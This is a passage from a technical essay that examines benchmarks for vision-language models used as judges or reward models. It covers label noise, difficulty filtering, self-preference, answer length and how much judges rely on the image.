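*DT2IT-MRM* reports that GPT-5.2 picks the chosen answer in 57.5% of general preference pairs, compared with 69.0% for the much older GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scores below its predecessor in this category. In both model families, the newer judge does better on knowledge and mathematics, where answer keys support the labels, and worse on the two general categories, where the labels depend only on annotators' judgment.

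| Judge | General correctness | General preference | Knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 78.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.6% | 67.8% | 73.9% | 68.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.4% | 60.7% | 78.1% | 76.3% |

The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 is about 75 pairs out of 654, too many to be due to chance. Random errors in the labels can't explain it either, because they pull every judge's score towards 50% but don't put a worse judge ahead of a better one. These errors may be one reason why even good judges stay near 70%.

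GPT-4o wrote some of the answers in this benchmark and could have favoured them when judging. Each pair uses two models drawn at random from six, so GPT-4o wrote an answer in only about a third of the pairs. Favouring its own answers would have had to raise its accuracy on those pairs by about 35 points to account for the whole gap. Skywork-VL Reward, which wrote none of the answers, also scores 68.5%.

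The test conditions may have differed, since GPT-4o's score matches the one in the original paper, whereas *DT2IT-MRM* reports its own run of GPT-5.2. Scores for related models on the full benchmark vary a lot between papers. *You Only Judge Once* gives 64.6% for GPT-5, while *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives 81.9% for GPT-5.4. Some of that difference must come from the models, but a spread this wide makes it risky to compare scores from separate runs.

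Newer judges may also penalize small errors more, though annotators were told to overlook them, and so might reject a richer answer that the annotators liked. Omni-RewardModel-BT, a scalar reward model whose training data included many pairs on hallucination, fits this pattern, with 71.3% on general correctness but only 58.4% on general preference. GPT-5.2 fits less well, because a judge that finds errors better should also have gained on general correctness, where GPT-5.2 lost about two points.

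I think the gap is more likely due to a difference in taste than a loss of ability, though the test conditions could account for part of it.

The small Llama-3.2-11B agrees with 65.8% of the preference labels but does no better than guessing on mathematics, so matching these labels apparently takes little skill at checking answers. Newer judges also don't always do worse on open-ended requests. On the general pairs of VL-RewardBench, *DT2IT-MRM* reports 68.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 43.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5.2 slightly ahead of GPT-4o. For now, a lower preference score is weak evidence of a worse judge. New annotators could help settle whether it indicates one by rereading the pairs on which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 disagree.

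### Ties, stated criteria and rankings

A benchmark can make the label less ambiguous by stating what "better" means for each item. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a written criterion along with the prompt and the two answers. In one example, a user asks how a painting conveys emotion. One answer describes swirling brushstrokes and contrasting colors, and the other compares the scene to a restless dream. The first is better if the criterion is art-historical accuracy, and the second is better if it is emotional resonance suited to a public exhibition.

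Judge models tend to be less accurate when the criterion they are given conflicts with their own preferences. Jin and colleagues first had judges choose without a criterion, then split the items by whether that choice matched the label. With the criterion supplied, accuracy was about 26% lower on the conflicting items than on the matching ones for GPT-4o-mini, and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this drop would occur even without such preferences, because the conflicting items also include ones where the judge had misread an answer or the image.

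The benchmark also allows ties. Its scores for prompts with an image and text answers imply that 98 of the 528 items, or about 19%, are ties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 76.3% of the untied items right, but 61.6% when ties are included and it can answer "tie". The accuracy expected from random guessing also falls, from 50% to 33%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A scalar reward model needs a threshold below which the gap between two rewards counts as a tie. Jin and colleagues use whichever threshold gives the highest accuracy on the benchmark, which inflates these models' scores.

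Good criteria are hard to write. Three PhD students annotated the samples, and the team discarded 23% because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed. Clear criteria evidently don't remove all disagreement, since the team reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70. Like kappa, this measure is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can handle more than two annotators.

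Yu and colleagues replace the single criterion with a checklist for each question. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a judge gives the answer no credit, half credit or full credit for it. The answer's score is the sum of each item's weight multiplied by its credit. For the beach photo, a checklist might give 3 points for the dog, 2 for the beach, and 1 each for the waves and the blue ball. The short caption would get 5 points and the long one 6.5, with half credit for the ball. This makes the trade-off between detail and accuracy explicit, but the score isn't reduced for false statements that the checklist doesn't cover. The long caption would still get 6.5 if it also mentioned a seagull that isn't in the photo.

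Checklists raised the accuracy of one open VLM, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, from 75.8% to 82.1% on Multimodal RewardBench but lowered it from 70.7% to 69.1% on MLLM-as-a-Judge. The checklists also include reference facts about the image, so some of the gain may come from giving the judge information it would otherwise have had to get from the image.

Full rankings also preserve more of the annotators' judgment. In MR²Bench-Image, from *You Only Judge Once*, people ranked eight answers to each of 240 prompts, which implies 28 comparisons per prompt and 6,720 in all. As judges, GPT-5 picked the best of four answers on 80% of the VQA prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 62.5%, where guessing would give 25%. GPT-5 also wrote one of the eight answers to each prompt, so part of its lead could come from favouring its own.

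A ranking still doesn't record how far apart two answers are. A judge that picks the second-best answer gets no credit, even if people could barely separate it from the best. People's preferences also don't always form a ranking, because they may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. For the companion video benchmark, the same researchers combined about 94,000 comparisons into a network of 57,998 preferences between answers, and had to delete 22% of those preferences to remove such loops. The final order is consistent, but it depends partly on which preferences the procedure deleted.

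## How hard pairs are selected and what this does to the scores

Strong judges get most ordinary preference pairs right. When Li and colleagues drew pairs at random from the five existing datasets used to build VL-RewardBench, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro each picked the chosen answer at least 95% of the time. A benchmark made of such pairs would show little difference between the two. Some benchmark builders therefore use difficulty filtering, in which a group of models judges the candidate pairs and the builders keep only those that the models get wrong or disagree on. This makes a benchmark harder, but it lowers some judges' scores more than others'.

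### Keeping the pairs that four small models get wrong

Li and colleagues filtered their general and hallucination pairs with four small VLMs: LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Each model judged each pair three times, with the answers in random order, and its majority verdict counted as its choice. They kept a pair only if all four models chose the rejected answer. This left 3,785 pairs, fewer than 5% of the candidates, since RLAIF-V alone, one of the five source datasets, has about 83,000 pairs according to *DT2IT-MRM*. Human checks then reduced the 3,785 pairs to 932.

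The reviewers had to discard so many pairs partly because a filter like this keeps mislabelled pairs as well as hard ones. Suppose each of the four models recognizes the better answer two thirds of the time, roughly what small models manage on random pairs, and that their mistakes are independent. All four get a correctly labelled pair wrong with probability (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2%. If the label is reversed, the models are marked wrong when they recognize the better answer, and all four do so with probability (2/3)⁴, or about 20%. A mislabelled pair is therefore 16 times as likely to pass the filter, and an error rate of 2% among the candidates becomes about 25% among the pairs that pass. Real models share many of their mistakes, which makes the ratio smaller, but mislabelled pairs are still more likely to pass.

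In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues found something similar in text benchmarks. In two datasets with labels from five annotators per example, the stronger the model used for filtering, the less the annotators had agreed about the examples that remained. Li and colleagues' human check should have removed many pairs of this kind from VL-RewardBench, but probably not all, since the reviewers agreed with each other on only about 85% of cases.

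### Scores below 50%

Li and colleagues compared their benchmark with two random samples from the same source datasets to find out how much of the difficulty came from the filter. One sample took equal numbers of pairs from each dataset, and the other matched the benchmark's mix. The "filtered pairs" column below is the mean of the general and hallucination categories, the two that went through the filter.

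| Judge | Filtered pairs | Random, equal shares | Random, benchmark's mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.6% | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.7% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | 38.3% | 70.2% | 67.3% |
| Molmo-7B | 31.5% | 59.6% | 62.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 26.2% | 66.1% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 25.3% | 68.6% | 66.5% |

Qwen2-VL-7B has an overall accuracy of 28.3% on VL-RewardBench, far below the 50% expected from guessing, but on random pairs it is right about two thirds of the time. It scores so low on the benchmark because it was one of the four models used to filter the pairs, and Li and colleagues kept only pairs that it had already got wrong.

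Qwen2-VL-7B scores above zero partly because the 318 reasoning pairs never went through this filter, and it gets 51.1% of those right. Its verdicts also vary from run to run. When Li and colleagues retested it on the filtered pairs, all of which it had failed once, it got about a fifth right, so some of its original failures were evidently bad luck.

The reasoning pairs are a useful comparison for the other judges too. All 16 models in the main test scored above 50% on them, but only five did on the hallucination pairs and only Gemini 1.5 Pro did on the general pairs, with 50.8%. Most of the 16 weren't used in the filtering, but they still fell below 50% because they make many of the same mistakes as the small models. The filter therefore also distorts any comparison between perception and reasoning on this benchmark.

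If all of Qwen2-VL-7B's wrong answers were real verdicts rather than unreadable replies, a judge that always gave the opposite verdict would have scored about 72% overall, higher than every model tested. That judge would be wrong on about two thirds of ordinary pairs. Li and colleagues describe Qwen2-VL-72B, which had a macro accuracy of 43.0%, as struggling to surpass random guessing. This is true on these pairs, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on unfiltered pairs.

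Selection may also explain two of their other findings. They report that majority voting hurts some judges. With five verdicts per pair instead of one, Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6, while GPT-4o gained. Voting makes a judge's more frequent verdict win more often, whether or not it is correct. If each verdict on a pair has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five independent verdicts is right only 32% of the time. Voting could well help the same judge on ordinary pairs, where it is usually right.

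The second finding is that training a VLM to judge raises its accuracy. A version of LLaVA-OneVision-7B trained to score each answer separately got 52.9%, 14.7 points more than the untrained model. The untrained model's score of about 38% was nearly 12 points below what random guessing would get. The training may have taught it to judge better, but any change that made its errors less like those of the filter models would also have raised its score.

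### Judges that resemble the filter

Suppose judges A and B each get 100 of 1,000 pairs wrong, including 50 that both get wrong. Both are 90% accurate. A builder who wants a harder benchmark keeps only the 100 pairs that A got wrong. A now scores 0%, while B scores 50% because it got half of those pairs right. If the builder had filtered with B instead, B would have scored 0% and A 50%.

If a third judge, C, gets 150 of the 1,000 pairs wrong, independently of A's errors, about 15 of its errors should fall among A's 100, so C scores about 85% on the filtered benchmark. C was the least accurate of the three judges on the full set but is by far the most accurate on the filtered one. A judge's accuracy on filtered pairs is one minus the share of the filter's errors that it repeats, which can be quite different from its accuracy on the other pairs.

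Filtering with several models still biases the scores against those models if a pair is kept only when all of them get it wrong. Keeping only the pairs that models A and B both get wrong leaves 50 pairs, and both score 0% on them.

Something like this seems to have happened in VL-RewardBench. Qwen2-VL-7B beats Molmo-7B by 9.0 points on the first random sample and by 3.7 on the second, but trails it by 6.2 points on the filtered pairs. The filter used Qwen2-VL-7B but not Molmo-7B. Sampling error could account for part of the reversal, but the filter would shift the scores in the same direction.

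Phang and colleagues tested the effect more thoroughly, with 18 language models and four text datasets. To filter each dataset, they trained simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples and removed the examples that most of the classifiers got right. They then ranked all 18 models on the remaining examples. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being ranked, that model never rose and usually fell several places, except for the weakest models, which had little room to fall.

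The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The filtered scores were so close that a few examples could change the ranking. Bias towards or against particular models therefore doesn't explain all of the changes in order.

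Models related to the filter models are probably at a disadvantage too, because they share training data or components and are therefore likely to make some of the same errors. *Lost in Translation* (2026) used part of VL-RewardBench in 25 languages and found that LLaVA-Critic-7B, a VLM trained specially for judging, scored below 50%. The paper takes this as a sign of poor generalization. But LLaVA-Critic is built on LLaVA-OneVision, and a version of LLaVA-OneVision was in the filter, so the low score might be partly due to errors the two models share. A test on random pairs would help distinguish the two explanations.

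VL-RewardBench is therefore a poor guide to whether a small Qwen or LLaVA model judges better than a small model from another family. It is fairer for comparing GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Pro, since neither was used to filter the pairs, although one might share more of the small models' errors than the other.

### Dropping the pairs on which judges agree

For the three image-generation tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues used a different filter. Nine VLMs judged every pair: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 2.5, three sizes of Gemma 3, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each judged the pair once in each order, which gave 18 verdicts. Hu and colleagues dropped the pair as too easy if at least 90% of the verdicts (17 or 18) favored the same answer, so two dissenting verdicts were enough to keep it.

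People labelled the pairs only after this step, so the filter couldn't use which answer was better. It removed pairs that nearly all the judges got right and pairs that nearly all of them got wrong. A mistake that almost every current judge makes will therefore rarely show up in these three tasks. Li and colleagues' filter kept the pairs that judges got wrong, so VL-RewardBench consists largely of mistakes that four models shared.

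A filter that drops pairs on which nearly all its judges agree pulls scores towards 50% but doesn't push those judges far below it. Suppose a judge is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and the filter drops 400 pairs, 380 of which the judge got right. Its score falls from 80% to 70% (420 of the remaining 600). The published scores fit this pattern. The weakest judges used in the filter, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored between 48% and 57% on the three tasks, and GPT-5 scored between 70% and 75%.

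Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could introduce bias, but argue that with nine varied judges and a 90% threshold, it removes only near-trivial pairs. This seems right. The filter may even have been less strict than it looks. If two judges always picked the first answer, they would together cast two dissenting verdicts on every pair, and the filter would remove nothing.

The multimodal reasoning task, the one closest to VQA, doesn't appear to have gone through this filter. Many judges still did poorly on it, with GPT-4o at 51.9% and all three Gemma models just under 50%. Without the filter, a score near 50% means roughly that the judge does little better than guessing on pairs of this kind.

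### The case for filtering with small models

Li and colleagues chose small models deliberately. They argue that pairs that current frontier models fail on would soon go out of date, and that any one model's failures may be specific to that model. They say that when several small models fail on the same pair, the cause is more likely to be a fundamental limitation of VLMs.

The comparison with random pairs supports part of this. Neither Gemini model helped with the filtering, but their accuracy fell from about 95% on random pairs to 54% and 62% on the filtered ones, so the difficulty extends beyond the four small models. The gap between the two Gemini models also grew, from less than one point on each random sample to 7.9 points on the filtered pairs, which helps a developer choose between two strong judges.

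But models can fail on the same examples for other reasons. Three of the four filter models belong to the LLaVA family, so they may share tendencies that other VLMs don't have. All four might prefer answers with more detail, as the judges of the restroom pair did, which would be a fault in judging rather than in vision. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtering with a diverse group of models could reduce the penalty on any one of them, but warn that this wouldn't stop the filter from favoring examples with disputed labels.

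The random pairs could have stayed in the benchmark as a second test. A judge's accuracy on them estimates how often it fails on pairs like those in the source datasets, which a developer needs to know to estimate how many wrong labels the judge would add to a training set. The filtered score instead measures how often the judge repeats a particular set of failures.

### How quickly the scores rose

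When VL-RewardBench came out in November 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best scores, with 62.5% macro accuracy and 67.2% overall accuracy. By April 2026, the 8B scalar reward model in *DT2IT-MRM* had reached 77.0% macro and 83.5% overall, halving the leading judge's overall error rate in 17 months.

| Judge | Design | Overall | Macro | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompted VLM | 67.2% | 62.5% | Li and colleagues |
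| GPT-5.2 | Prompted VLM | 70.2% | 67.0% | *DT2IT-MRM* |
| GPT-5 | Prompted VLM | – | 75.0% | *You Only Judge Once* |
| Skywork-VL Reward, 7B | Scalar reward model | 73.1% | 69.0% | *DT2IT-MRM* |
| DT2IT-MRM, 8B | Scalar reward model | 83.5% | 77.0% | *DT2IT-MRM* |
| Molmo2-4B reward model | Scores several answers together | – | 82.2% | *You Only Judge Once* |

Not every new reward model scores this high. In the same month, *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported 73.1% overall and 71.8% macro for VL-MDR, a 7B model trained to score answers on separate qualities such as reasoning and object location. BaseReward's reported overall accuracy is 82.2%, but *DT2IT-MRM* points out that this doesn't match the model's category scores. Weighted by the number of pairs in each category, those scores would give about 86%.

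*You Only Judge Once* reports 82.2% macro accuracy, which should also be read with some caution. In its comparison of scoring methods, the same Molmo2-4B base model, scoring several answers together in the same way, gets only 62.1%. Something else in the training, perhaps the data, must account for the other 20 points.

Scores for untrained judges can vary even more from paper to paper. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, macro accuracy is 36.9% in *Learning What Matters*, 49.5% in *DT2IT-MRM* and 66.7% in *You Only Judge Once*. The papers can't all have used the same procedure, and the 30-point spread is larger than the rise in the top score since 2024. Gains measured within a single paper are safer evidence. In *DT2IT-MRM*, the trained 8B model beats GPT-5.2 by 10 points in macro accuracy and 13 in overall accuracy.

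Most of that lead comes from hallucination, the largest of the categories Li and colleagues filtered. The 8B model, which was trained on preference data, gets 91.3% of those pairs right. GPT-5.2 gets 71.8%, slightly less than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older general model, got in 2024. On reasoning, the 8B model and GPT-5.2 both score 76.7%. The 8B model's training on other pairs from the same source datasets would have made it familiar with the kinds of error in the benchmark.

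Other general models have improved more. *Lost in Translation* reports 78.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in English, but it uses only a subset of the benchmark, so this score isn't directly comparable with the ones above.

A judge can do well without being trained on human preferences. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues froze a 32B VLM and trained a few thousand additional parameters to turn its internal states into a reward. Each training pair consisted of an ordinary web caption and an altered copy that, for example, changed a red fence to a blue one. The resulting judge beat GPT-4o by 6.6 points on VL-RewardBench. Some of that lead probably comes from the newer VLM underneath, since *You Only Judge Once* reports a macro accuracy of 67.1% for Qwen3-VL-32B when simply prompted, nearly five points above GPT-4o.

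Given these results, it is hard to argue that the filter found fundamental limitations of VLMs, at least for hallucination. The pairs it selected stayed difficult for prompted judges longer than for trained ones, and the best trained judges have little room to improve in that category. The *DT2IT-MRM* model, at 91.3%, gets about 65 of the 749 hallucination pairs wrong, and some of those may be mislabeled.

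## What the pairs measure about answering questions on images

Category scores are often taken as evidence of what a judge can see or work out, but the strength of that evidence depends on the form of the answers. Judging single-letter answers is almost the same task as answering the question, while judging paragraph-long answers also requires finding which of many statements is wrong and deciding how much the error matters.

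### Short answers

In one of the VQA pairs that Yasunaga and colleagues published, the question asks for the name of the place in an image, with Illinois, West Virginia, Massachusetts and Ohio as options. The chosen answer is "C", for Massachusetts, and the rejected answer is "D", for Ohio, so the judge has to choose between only two of the four options.

Suppose a judge knows the answer to a share p of such questions and guesses on the rest. It gets half of its guesses right, so

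accuracy = p + (1 − p)/2, which gives p = 2 × accuracy − 1

GPT-4o judged 87.2% of the 1,200 VQA pairs correctly, so by this formula it judged about 74% of them correctly without guessing. If it had to answer the questions itself and they all had four options, a guess would be right a quarter of the time and it would score about 81%. The judging score is six points higher just because there are two options instead of four.

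The formula assumes that a judge either can identify the right answer or guesses at random, but a judge that can't name the place might still be able to rule out Ohio. If GPT-4o could rule out the rejected answer in a quarter of the cases where it couldn't identify the right one, the same 87.2% would mean that it could identify the right answer in only 66% of cases.

The formula doesn't work for weak judges. LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 51.8%, which would mean that it could answer fewer than 4% of the questions. This is implausible for a model built to answer questions about images. It also scored within about five points of 50% in every other category except social bias, so it probably had trouble with the judging task itself, or chose mostly by position. A high score on short pairs is therefore good evidence that a model can answer the questions, but a score near 50% is poor evidence that it can't.

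### Long answers

GPT-4o scored only 62.6% on general correctness, where the answers are long. Of the 623 pairs in this category, 402 are detailed captions rather than answers to questions in the usual sense. To judge them, a model has to check each statement against the image, notice anything important missing, and decide whether the mistakes it finds are serious.

A judge that makes few mistakes on individual statements can still often pick the wrong caption. Suppose two captions make 15 statements each, and the only false one is in the rejected caption. The judge assesses each statement correctly 95% of the time, picks the caption in which it finds fewer errors, and guesses if the numbers are equal. It will pick the chosen caption only about 77% of the time, because it sometimes misses the real error and often marks at least one of the 29 true statements as false. If it is right about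 90% of statements, the figure falls to about 69%. A score in the sixties is therefore compatible with fairly good vision. The same problem arises in VL-RewardBench, where the median answer has 99 words, enough for a dozen or more such statements.

The labels for long answers are also less certain than an answer key, but the general correctness pairs must be harder to judge as well. If GPT-4o's true accuracy were 87.2% on both kinds of pair, about a third of the general correctness labels would have to be wrong to lower its score to 62.6%.

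Across the eight judges that Yasunaga and colleagues tested, accuracy on short VQA pairs correlates with accuracy on general correctness at about 0.94. Models that answer better also tend to judge long answers better, although a high correlation is easy to get with so few models of such different strength. The best and worst judges are 35 points apart on VQA but only 10 points apart on general correctness, where the answers are long. Newer models have not clearly improved; GPT-5.2 scores 60.7%, as reported above.

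A different kind of test suggests that much of the difficulty of judging comes from having to work out the answer. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs 522 questions about images and videos, such as whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars. The models answered in their own words, and a judge marked each answer against a reference answer and a checklist, both written by people. The main judge, Claude Opus 5, got only 30.5% of the questions right when it answered them itself. Yet when GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash marked the same answers from five models, any two of the three judges agreed on more than 95% of them.

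The judges could share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that they are accurate. Still, a model that usually can't answer a question can apparently grade other models' answers consistently when it has the correct answer. The judge of a preference pair usually has no reference answer, so it has to get the facts from the image.

### Is perception the bottleneck?

Li and colleagues concluded from VL-RewardBench that judges are limited mainly by basic visual perception and that their reasoning is more robust. Their evidence is the error tags described earlier, which sort mistakes into existence, recognition, visual attributes, counting and other errors. A tag describes the mistake, which may differ from what the user asked about. For example, a request to describe a kitchen can produce an existence error if one answer mentions a kettle that isn't in the image.

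For each type, Li and colleagues calculated the share of pairs that a judge got wrong, treating all 318 reasoning pairs as one more type. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B on 80.9% of the recognition pairs. The average error rate on reasoning was 41.8%.

These rates aren't comparable, because only the perception pairs went through the small-model filter. Poor vision alone can't explain an error rate of 67.9%, since a judge guessing without seeing the image would be wrong only half the time.

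The order reverses on unfiltered pairs. Li and colleagues tested six judges on random pairs from the general and hallucination datasets, and all six did better on these than on the reasoning pairs. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the difference was about 31 points.

This doesn't show that reasoning is the bottleneck either, because many of the random pairs are easy, while the reasoning pairs compare answers of similar length from three strong commercial models. A fair comparison would need perception and reasoning pairs that were made and selected in the same way.

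The "reasoning" type also includes perception errors, because many of its problems depend on a figure. If a judge misreads an angle in a diagram and then reasons correctly from the wrong value, its error counts as a reasoning error. Without tags on these pairs, there is no way to tell how often this happened.

Li and colleagues also found that larger models improved more on perception than on reasoning. Between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2-VL, the error rate on counting fell from 74.1% to 55.9%, whereas larger models cut reasoning errors by only 6.0 points on average. The counting result is weak evidence, because the drop amounts to about 11 of 60 pairs and the 7B version was one of the four models in the filter. Llama-3.2 was not in the filter and shows a similar pattern, gaining 18.9 points on hallucination and 5.1 on reasoning between its 11B and 90B versions. But the 11B version is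 probably more likely than the 90B to share the errors of the 7B models in the filter, so some of the 90B version's gain may come from making different mistakes.

A judge's strengths also depend on how it gives its verdict. Li and colleagues tested two judges trained from the same VLM, LLaVA-OneVision. The one that scored each answer separately did 9.1 points better on hallucination, while the one that compared the answers directly did better on reasoning, with 60.0%. Perhaps a second description makes it harder to check the first against the image, while a second solution makes a faulty step easier to find.

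Other results contradict the claim that perception is always the weaker side. In Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-4o did much better on the VQA pairs than on knowledge or mathematics, partly because the VQA answers are short. On VL-RewardBench itself, the 8B reward model from *DT2IT-MRM* does better on hallucination than on reasoning, partly because it was trained on the same source datasets the benchmark uses. If a change in answer length or training data can reverse which side is weaker, the order isn't a general property of VLMs.

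### Evidence from ordinary questions

Better evidence on perception comes from tests in which models answer questions themselves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

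This test also selected for difficulty, since at least one of five models had to fail each original prompt at least once in four tries. But Kelly and colleagues applied that rule to both text and image prompts, so it didn't single out perception the way Li and colleagues' filter did.

The share of wrong answers that come from visual perception prompts isn't an error rate, because it depends on how many of the prompts are visual. If half of them were, a 73% share would mean that models failed on them 2.7 times as often as on the rest. If three quarters were, the two error rates would be about the same. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less on visual prompts than on text and symbolic ones, a result that doesn't depend on the mix of prompts. One would expect this if the model had misread the image at the start. But the prompts are simple by design, so the result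 doesn't show that models are better at hard reasoning than at visual perception.

Guo and colleagues don't describe selecting tasks by whether models failed them. Human reviewers cut 3,466 draft tasks to 522, rejecting any that were ambiguous or on which people disagreed. The researchers then attributed 53% of 8,573 failed answers to perception, 41% to "latent inference" (working out something the image doesn't show, such as a person's motive) and 5% to reasoning.

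The reviewers had excluded tasks that needed calculation or specialist knowledge, so the 5% is unsurprising. The 53% for perception is more informative, because they had also excluded tasks that a close-up of the right part of the image would make obvious. It might even be too low, because Guo and colleagues count the largest single cause, missing a decisive visual cue (21%), as latent inference. Counting it as perception would raise the perception share to 74%. However, these figures combine images with videos, and most models did worse on videos.

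Guo and colleagues also let some models use tools to inspect the images and videos again. Failures fell from 944 to 759 overall, and missed cues fell from 154 to 110. But mistakes about depth barely changed, from 102 to 101. In these, a model treats things that overlap in a flat picture as lined up in space. A judge with a zoom tool might therefore find a small object it had overlooked and still misjudge whether a van would fit in a parking space.

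These two tests support Li and colleagues' view of perception better than the error rates in their own paper do, at least for questions that people find simple. The tests don't support their other claim, that reasoning is robust, because neither test includes much difficult reasoning.

### Newer judges on harder pairs

The multimodal reasoning task in Multimodal RewardBench 2 is a harder test of judging answers about images. GPT-4o does little better than guessing on it, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge Hu and colleagues tested, scores 79.5%. The best open model they tested, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, scores 57.3%.

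Judges strongly favor an answer with pictures over one without, so these scores reflect both the ability to judge an answer and a preference for pictures. The table separates mixed pairs, in which only one answer has pictures, from pairs in which both answers contain only text. The last two columns cover only the mixed pairs in which the rejected answer reaches a wrong result.

| Judge | All pairs | Text only, rejected has faulty reasoning | Text only, rejected has wrong result | Mixed, chosen has pictures | Mixed, rejected has pictures |
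|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 55.8% | 56.5% | 80.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% | 60.7% | 56.9% | 80.0% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 63.0% | 65.6% | 79.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 75.9% | 80.3% | 88.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 75.5% | 82.5% | 87.0% | 72.0% |

This bias only partly explains GPT-4o's low score, since the model is right only about 56% of the time even when both answers are plain text. The bias also makes GPT-5's overall score considerably understate its ability. GPT-5 gets about 79% of the text-only pairs right, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 80%, but trails it by more than nine points on the whole task. A developer who needs a judge for ordinary VQA answers would learn more from the text-only pairs than from the overall score.

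Hu and colleagues report a further subset with text-only answers, which also seems to be limited to prompts with one image. This subset is the closest match to ordinary VQA. GPT-5 gets 83.8% of its pairs right, Qwen3-VL-32B 69.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 53.7%. UnifiedReward, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained on human preferences, gets 55.1%, so the training improved this judge's accuracy only slightly.

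The pairs with faulty reasoning help separate judging from answering, because knowing the right result doesn't help a judge choose between the two answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each get about three quarters of the text-only pairs of this kind right. The published percentages imply only 112 such pairs, so the margin of error is about eight points, but both scores are still well above 50%. These judges must be using something besides the result. They may be checking the steps against the image, or they may have learned what a poor argument looks like.

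### Visual abilities the pairs leave out

The existing pairs cover visual abilities unevenly. Nearly 60% of the tagged pairs in VL-RewardBench are about whether something is in the image. The recognition tag covers text, position, scenes and faces together, so a judge's score on it can't show whether the judge reads signs well but confuses left and right. All the prompts use a single image, so none of the pairs test comparisons between images.

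Yasunaga and colleagues list a wider set of skills for their VQA pairs, including spatial recognition and physical, social and temporal reasoning, but report only one accuracy for all 1,200 pairs. The reasoning prompts in Multimodal RewardBench 2 test spatial reasoning and fine perception, but Hu and colleagues break down the scores by the form of the answers and the type of error, not by visual skill.

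*HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of human-like visual perception in VLMs, sorts its 2,876 questions into 21 much finer groups, including tracing a line, recognizing a contour, identifying a mirror image and working out directions from another viewpoint. VL-RewardBench has no separate tag for any of these. The 51 pairs it tags as other errors may include a few that test such abilities, but too few to measure any one of them.

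Guo and colleagues' results suggest that some of the missing abilities matter for everyday questions. Mistakes about size and fit caused 62% of the failures on questions about whether an action was possible, and mistakes about which way something was facing caused 42% of the failures on questions about what would happen next. Existing scores give little evidence of whether a judge could catch such mistakes in another model's answer.

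Benchmark builders could turn questions like these into pairs with the method Yasunaga and colleagues used for mathematics, but they would need more questions for some abilities. *HumanSightBench* has only 25 questions on line tracing, and a judge's score of about 50% on 25 pairs would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

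## Picking the chosen answer without looking at the image

The judges in the tests described so far all received the image, but they may not have needed it. A judge can sometimes pick the chosen answer from the question and the two answers alone. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, ran six VLMs on the same pairs with and without the image, and they call the difference the image reliance score:

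image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge, with image | Without | VL-RewardBench, with image | Without | Difference, MLLM-as-a-Judge | Difference, VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.45% | 65.46% | 61.12% | 57.92% | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.92% | 64.94% | 56.25% | 53.71% | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.28% | 62.46% | 59.46% | 55.44% | 2.82 | 4.02 |
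| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.21% | 53.32% | 44.76% | 42.63% | 2.89 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58.95% | 59.96% | 48.83% | 46.31% | −1.01 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.35% | 65.48% | 56.01% | 54.13% | −0.13 | 1.88 |

Without the image, GPT-4o scored about one point lower on MLLM-as-a-Judge and three points lower on VL-RewardBench. No judge dropped much more than four points, and two scored slightly higher on MLLM-as-a-Judge. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges make little use of the image, and they attribute this to a preference for more informative answers.

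### A preference for the more informative answer

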